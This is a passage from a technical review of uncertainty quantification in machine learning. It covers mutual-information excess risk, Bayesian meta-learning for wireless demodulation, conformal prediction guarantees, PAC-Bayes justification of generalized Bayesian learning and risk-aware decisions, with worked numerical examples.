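They describe Δ as the excess risk due to misspecification, but it can be negative because it is a difference between two risks rather than a divergence. In the Gaussian example with unlimited past tasks, if the true noise variance is 0.25 but the learner assumes 1, the data are easier to predict than the learner's model implies. Δ is then −0.330 and the total "excess" is −0.253 nats, even though the learner's loss is 0.440 nats above that of a predictor given W and the true noise variance. The total is misleading because its baseline, H(Y|X,W), is computed under the wrong model. Measuring from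 the best prediction under Q would avoid negative values, but it requires knowing Q.

### Is mutual information the right measure?

Some researchers object to using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, even with exact inference and the right model. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue that such a measure should be highest when the learner knows nothing. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before any toss, mutual information is 0.193 nats, so only 28% of the uncertainty is attributed to lack of knowledge, and the remaining 0.500 nats (72%) to chance. Mutual information reaches its maximum, 0.693 nats, when the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, although the learner then knows much more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures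 conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also object that the mutual information changes when a belief moves but keeps its width. This is true, but the change in their example is small. They report that the value doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 bits when a uniform belief moves from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85, but direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043. Their claim that spreading a belief more widely around the same mean can lower the mutual information is wrong, because entropy is a concave function.

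The coin figures are correct as excess risks. Knowing nothing about the coin's bias adds an average of only 0.193 nats to the loss on the next toss, while being unsure whether the coin has two heads or two tails adds 0.693. The MEMR measures how much ignorance increases the expected loss on one prediction, and this increase can be small even when ignorance is great. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) give this view a general basis in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and its loss, so that log-loss leads to entropy and squared error to variance.

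For a particular data set, however, mutual information only estimates how far the entropy of the prediction will eventually fall, and the estimate can be poor. Before any toss, the coin formula gives an expected fall of 0.193 nats. If the coin is fair, the entropy will not fall at all, and if it has two heads, the entropy will fall by 0.693 nats. The formula is right only on average over the coins that the prior allows.

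*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a measure that compares possible models with each other instead of with their average. For the unknown coin, it gives 0.5 nats instead of 0.193. But it is infinite for the coin with two heads or two tails, so it does not meet Wimmer and colleagues' requirement either. It also no longer equals the excess risk under log-loss.

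Wimmer and colleagues also tested neural networks on images. In three of four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, although more data should not affect it. With exact inference and the right model, its average cannot change, which is why it stays at 0.500 in the coin table. The fall therefore points to approximate inference or a wrong model, and not necessarily to a fault in the measure.

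*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) criticizes the idea that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty, using a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training input is 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. The learner must predict the label at input 1, and that label equals a hidden bit. The mutual information stays at 0.693 nats however many training samples arrive, but a single sample at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

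This is compatible with Xu and Raginsky's definition, but their bound fails here. The training data carry no information about the hidden bit, so I(W;Z)/m is zero. The averaging argument requires the new sample to come from the same distribution as the training samples, and Young's new sample does not. Whether epistemic uncertainty can be reduced therefore depends on which data the learner can collect. The same is true of the MEMR, since in the Gaussian example samples from the new task can remove the last 0.077 nats but past tasks cannot.

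Young also tested a common substitute for mutual information, the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks. In a noisy version of the problem, the true mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout training. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because they all successfully learned the same hedged prediction, but the uncertainty about the hidden bit did not shrink.

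## From the theory to claims about reliable AI, 2021 to 2026

The excess-risk bounds describe an ideal Bayesian learner, which engineers can only approximate. In their applied papers, Simeone and his coauthors claim that the approximation is still useful. In *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Reliable and Efficient AI-Based Demodulation* (2022), Cohen, Park and colleagues wrote that a radio receiver combining Bayesian learning with meta-learning can adapt from few pilots and attach trustworthy confidence levels to its decisions.

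### Calibrated predictions from few pilots

A receiver is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the symbols it identifies with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Calibration matters because the error-correcting decoder that follows relies on those confidence levels.

Cohen and colleagues measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If half the predictions have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the rest have confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.60, the ECE is 0.05. A receiver can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. If it always gives each of 16 symbols a probability of 1/16, its ECE is near zero, but it is wrong 15 times out of 16.

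In their simulation, each device used 16 symbols, and both the path through the air and the device's electronics distorted the signal. The receiver had eight pilots from a new device, each a different symbol. Conventional learning from these pilots alone had an error rate of at least 0.5, because the pilots covered only half the symbols. They compared Bayesian meta-learning with "frequentist" meta-learning, which learns a starting point from past devices and then gives every network weight a single value. The Bayesian version gives each weight a probability distribution and averages the predictions of 100 networks drawn from these distributions.

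Both kinds of meta-learning clearly outperformed conventional learning in tests on 50 new transmissions of 4,000 symbols each. The Bayesian version made slightly fewer errors and had a lower ECE than the frequentist one, which tended to be overconfident. Cohen, Park and colleagues had reported the same two advantages in an earlier conference paper, *Learning to Learn to Demodulate with Uncertainty Quantification via Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2021). The Bayesian version requires running 100 networks instead of one for every received symbol.

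"Few pilots" describes only the new device. Each past transmission supplied four pilots for adaptation and another 3,000 for scoring the result, far more than a short packet from a small device would contain. The ECE also rose as the number of past transmissions grew. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the meta-learner was overfitting, but this is doubtful because the meta-generalization gap normally shrinks with more tasks.

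Exact Bayesian inference with a well-specified model is calibrated because its probabilities are the true ones given the data. The demodulator departs from this ideal by using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior and giving the prior only a tenth of its normal weight. It also uses a single value of the hyperparameter U, which omits the environment-level uncertainty that dominates when past tasks are few. Cohen and colleagues left modeling that uncertainty to future work. The evidence for better calibration is therefore experimental and comes from simulated channels.

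### Choosing which tasks to learn from

Cohen and colleagues also used epistemic uncertainty to decide which data to collect next. They assumed that the meta-learner has a simulator that can generate pilots for any channel. After t tasks, the learner has a distribution q_i over model parameters for each task i. It then looks for the parameter w with the highest "surprise",

s(w) = −log[(1/t) Σ q_i(w)],

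which is large where none of the past tasks makes w plausible. Next it finds a channel for which w would be a good receiver, and simulates data from that channel.

They tested this on a receiver with two antennas that recovers a symbol as a weighted sum of the two signals. If the most surprising weights are 0.5 and 0, the learner simulates a channel with gains of 2 and 0. Without noise, those weights recover the symbol exactly on this channel. Over 100 repetitions, this method needed far fewer tasks than random selection to reach a given error.

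The surprise score measures how unfamiliar a task is, not how much the task would improve predictions, so it is not the mutual information of the excess-risk theory. With Gaussian distributions, the score grows without limit as w moves away from the past tasks, so the search needs a boundary. Cohen and colleagues considered only weights of length at most 1, a region chosen to match the circular symmetry of the problem. The generalization bounds do not cover the method because they assume that past tasks are independent draws from the environment.

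The group turned to formal guarantees at about the same time. Park, Cohen and Simeone wrote in *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (2022) that Bayesian learning does not formally guarantee calibration under practical conditions. The four researchers who wrote the demodulation studies later applied conformal prediction to wireless models too, in a paper that *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites.

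### Conformal prediction

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) separates tools that improve calibration in experiments from those that certify reliability. Conformal prediction belongs to the second group. It turns a model's outputs into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen average probability, 1 − α. The split version works as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data and set aside m examples for calibration.
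2. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the model fits it badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and the nine calibration scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90. Then k = 8 and the threshold is 0.75, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives four labels the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives one label a probability of 0.90, the set contains only that label.

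The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The set misses the true label only if that rank is ninth or tenth, which has probability 0.2. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model or on a correct prior.

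However, the probability is an average over inputs. A model whose sets are always right for 80% of inputs and always wrong for the other 20% meets an 80% guarantee. Simeone and Romano note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

The probability is also an average over calibration sets. With nine calibration examples and a target of 80%, about one calibration set in five gives true coverage below 70%. Risk-controlling prediction sets, a related method, instead keep the expected loss below a limit with high probability over the calibration data.

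If the calibration examples come from a different distribution than the new example, coverage can fall by up to twice the weighted average total variation distance between their distributions and the new example's. An average distance of 0.05 can therefore reduce a 90% guarantee to 80%.

### Guarantees from few samples

With eight calibration examples and a target of 90%, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. The eight pilots in the demodulation study are therefore too few for a useful 90% set, even if the receiver uses all of them for calibration.

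Park and colleagues tackled this shortage with cross-validation. The learner divides the m samples into K groups and trains K models, each without one of the groups. It scores each sample with the model that did not train on it, so every sample serves for both training and calibration. A candidate label for a new input gets the lowest of its K scores, which makes the sets larger but protects the guarantee. The tolerated error must satisfy

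α ≥ 1/(m + 1) + (1 − K/m)/(K + 1).

With eight samples, this minimum is 0.11 if each sample forms its own group and 0.21 with four groups. A 90% guarantee still requires at least nine samples.

Their method, meta-XB, uses past tasks to choose the hyperparameter U that makes the prediction sets smallest on average. The coverage guarantee holds for each new task separately, because it requires only that the task's own samples be exchangeable. If the past tasks are irrelevant, the sets grow but their coverage stays valid. By contrast, *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) uses past tasks to predict the threshold, and its guarantee holds only on average over tasks. Average coverage of 90% would allow sets that are always right for nine devices and always wrong for the tenth.

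The environment-level meta-generalization bound can in principle limit how much the average size of prediction sets on past tasks differs from the average on a new task, because a set's size cannot exceed the number of labels. Coverage does not require such a bound.

Synthetic data can also supplement a small calibration set. Simeone and Romano describe a method that calibrates on real and synthetic data together, then limits the harm from poor synthetic data. It adds to the prediction set any label that real data alone would include at a looser error level, α + ε, and removes any label that real data alone would exclude at level α. With eight real calibration examples, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, coverage is at least 80% however poor the synthetic data are. If the synthetic data match the real distribution, coverage reaches 90%, and the sets need not contain every label.

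### From the generalization gap to the size of the sets

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any model, so a bad model produces large, uninformative prediction sets. In *Generalization and Informativeness of Conformal Prediction*, Zecchin, Park and colleagues (2024) bounded the average size of these sets using the model's generalization properties. This is the most direct link between the group's bounds and its work on reliability, although it concerns a single task rather than meta-learning.

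Classification with ten labels and a score of 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one shows how the bound works. If the model is right on at least k of the m calibration examples, each set contains just the predicted label. Otherwise each set contains all ten. The average size therefore depends on the chance that a model of a given accuracy gets fewer than k examples right. Let a be the training accuracy minus an allowance for the generalization gap. If a is at least p = (k − 1)/m, then

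average size ≤ 1 + 9 · exp(−m · d(p‖a)),

where d(p‖a) = p log(p/a) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − a)). For a target coverage of 90%, the bound gives:

| Accuracy after the allowance | 100 calibration examples | 500 calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.1 labels | 1.0 |
| 0.92 | 8.0 labels | 3.5 |

With 100 calibration examples, the bound nearly quadruples if the guaranteed accuracy falls by three points. The bound is not tight. If the true accuracy is 0.95, the exact average size with 100 examples is 1.25 labels.

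The allowance depends on the mutual information I(W;Z). For several training algorithms, including some that add noise to gradient descent, I(W;Z) grows only as the logarithm of the number of training samples. Zecchin and colleagues convert this average into a statement that holds with high probability over the training data. The resulting allowance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training samples.

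They tested the predicted trends on handwritten digits and house prices, with models trained on 100 or 500 samples. As predicted, the models with more training data produced smaller sets. But for 500 samples and 90% confidence, the allowance in their formula is at least 0.52, even if the model carries no information about its training data. The bound would then require a training accuracy above 1 at every coverage level in the digit experiment. Even a model with perfect training accuracy would need roughly 17,500 training samples for the formula to give a useful bound for 90% coverage. The experiments therefore support the predicted trends but do not support the numerical guarantee.

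In one narrow range of coverage levels, the prediction sets in the digit experiment also grew toward their limiting size as calibration data increased, whereas the bound predicts that they shrink toward it. This can happen when the model's accuracy is just below the target coverage, because more calibration data then make it more certain that a single label is not enough to reach the target.

Simeone and Romano summarize the result by saying that a smaller generalization error directly makes the sets more informative. This holds only if training accuracy stays the same. A model that is right half the time on both training and new data has no generalization gap, yet its 90% sets in this example would almost always contain all ten labels.

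### When the inputs change

*Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to cases where the distribution of inputs changes after training but the relation between inputs and labels does not. To account for this shift, weighted conformal risk control weights each calibration example by the ratio of its input's probability in deployment to its probability in training. If the user knows these ratios, the method keeps the average of a chosen loss below a limit.

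The example is locating a device from the signal strengths measured at 137 base stations between Antwerp and Ghent. The predicted region is a circle, and the loss is the distance from the circle to the device's true position. The operator switches off some of the stations 50% of the time during training, and 50%, 75% or 90% of the time in deployment.

The bound on the size of the circles contains a term that more training data cannot remove, L√(log R), where L is the largest possible loss and R is the largest weight. In the 90% case, R is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the term is 0.77L, so the bound is informative only if the user tolerates an average loss above 77% of the maximum. The bound is not informative if the user tolerates a loss of 1 km over an area that includes two cities.

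The experiment was more encouraging than the bound. With 500 calibration examples, the circles were about the same size in all three cases. With 100, they grew markedly. The weights explain part of this, because 100 examples weighted for the 90% case carry about as much information as 61 unweighted ones. When Zecchin and colleagues divided 1,500 examples between training and calibration, it was better to use more of them for calibration when the shift was larger.

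In practice, users must usually estimate the weights. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that no check on unlabelled data can detect some failures, so users need some labelled examples from deployment. For instance, the relation between inputs and labels may change while the inputs look the same as before.

### What the bounds justify

In their review, Simeone and Romano use the generalization bounds to justify a training method called generalized Bayesian learning. They write that the bounds provide no "actionable quantification of uncertainty for individual inputs", and they assign that task to conformal prediction. Mutual information can vary by input, but it requires a well-specified model.

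Ordinary Bayesian learning multiplies a prior p(w) by the likelihood of the data. The generalized version replaces the likelihood with any training loss L_train:

q(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(−λ m L_train(w)).

The constant λ sets how strongly the m samples are weighted relative to the prior. With the log-loss and λ = 1, the result is the ordinary posterior. If two models are equally likely under the prior and have average training losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on ten samples, the model with the lower loss gets a probability of 0.88 for λ = 1, but only 0.55 for λ = 0.1.

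This q minimizes the free energy,

m E_q[L_train(W)] + (1/λ) KL(q‖p).

The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior, penalizes moving away from the learner's earlier beliefs. Simeone and Romano point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form. In that case, q is the language model being trained, p is the pre-trained model, and the loss is the negative of a learned reward.

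The justification comes from a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Fix a prior and a constant μ > 0 before seeing the data, and let the loss lie between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, every distribution q satisfies

E_q[population loss] ≤ E_q[L_train(W)] + μC²/(8m) + [KL(q‖p) + log(1/δ)]/μ.

Because this bound holds for every q at once, the learner can choose the q that minimizes the right-hand side. Only the training loss and KL(q‖p)/μ depend on q. If μ = λm, their sum is the free energy divided by m, so the generalized posterior is the best choice.

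Unlike the mutual-information bound, this one applies to the particular data set the engineer has, and the engineer can calculate it without knowing the data distribution. The two bounds are closely related because, if the prior is the average of q over all possible data sets, the average of KL(q‖p) is the mutual information between the model and the data.

With 10,000 samples, a loss between 0 and 1, a divergence of 50 nats, μ = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.051. With 100 samples and the same divergence, this limit is at least 0.51 for any μ. The argument is therefore least informative when data are scarce, though Simeone and Romano present it as a justification for those settings.

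The bound also does not single out the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Setting λ = 1 means μ = m, and the term μC²/(8m) then stays at C²/8 regardless of the number of samples. The demodulator's reduced weight on the prior corresponds to λ = 10, which makes this term 1.25 even for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The log-loss used there has no upper limit, so this form of the bound does not apply to it. A low average loss also does not ensure that the confidence levels are right.

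### Prior-fitted networks

The demodulator has to approximate a new posterior for every device. Prior-fitted networks, which Simeone and Romano include among the "post-Bayes" methods, avoid this step. Engineers train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on many synthetic data sets, each drawn from a chosen prior. The network receives examples from one data set as context and learns to predict further labels from the same set. Given a real data set, it predicts labels in one pass, without further training.

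This is a form of Bayesian meta-learning in which each synthetic data set is a task. If the tasks are coins whose biases are uniform between 0 and 1, a well-trained network should reproduce the exact Bayesian predictions. Only computing power limits the supply of tasks, so a shortage of past tasks is no longer the main difficulty. The method still assumes that the model is well specified. A network trained on uniform biases will make the same predictions even for a coin from a mint that makes only fair coins. Researchers have applied such networks to tables of data, causal inference and Bayesian optimization.

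### Matching the uncertainty to the decision

By July 2026, Simeone was tying the choice between probabilities and prediction sets to the decision maker's aim. Suppose a transmitter can send at a low rate, which always earns 4, or at a high rate, which earns 10 if the channel is good and loses 50 if it is bad. The channel is bad with probability 0.05. A risk-neutral agent maximizes the expected payoff, so it needs this probability. It chooses the high rate because that earns 7 on average.

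A risk-averse agent might instead want the highest payoff it can secure with 99% probability. It needs only a set that contains the true state of the channel with that probability. Here the set must include both "good" and "bad", so the agent chooses the low rate, whose worst outcome is better than the high rate's. If the agent requires only 90% probability, the set can leave out "bad", and the agent chooses the high rate.

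If the true probability is unknown, the agent can recalibrate a fixed predictor against data, prepare for the worst of a range of distributions, or take a Bayesian average over them. These approaches can lead to different decisions. For example, if the probability of a bad channel is either 0.02 or 0.15, an agent that prepares for the worst expects 1 from the high rate and chooses the low one. A Bayesian agent that considers both values equally likely expects 4.9 and chooses the high rate.

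Simeone holds that a reliable decision also requires a guarantee on the payoff the agent will obtain. Conformal coverage gives such a guarantee to an agent that plans for the worst case within the prediction set, because the payoff is at least as good as planned whenever the set contains the true outcome. It gives no comparable guarantee to a risk-neutral agent, whose expected payoff also depends on how bad the outcomes outside the set are.
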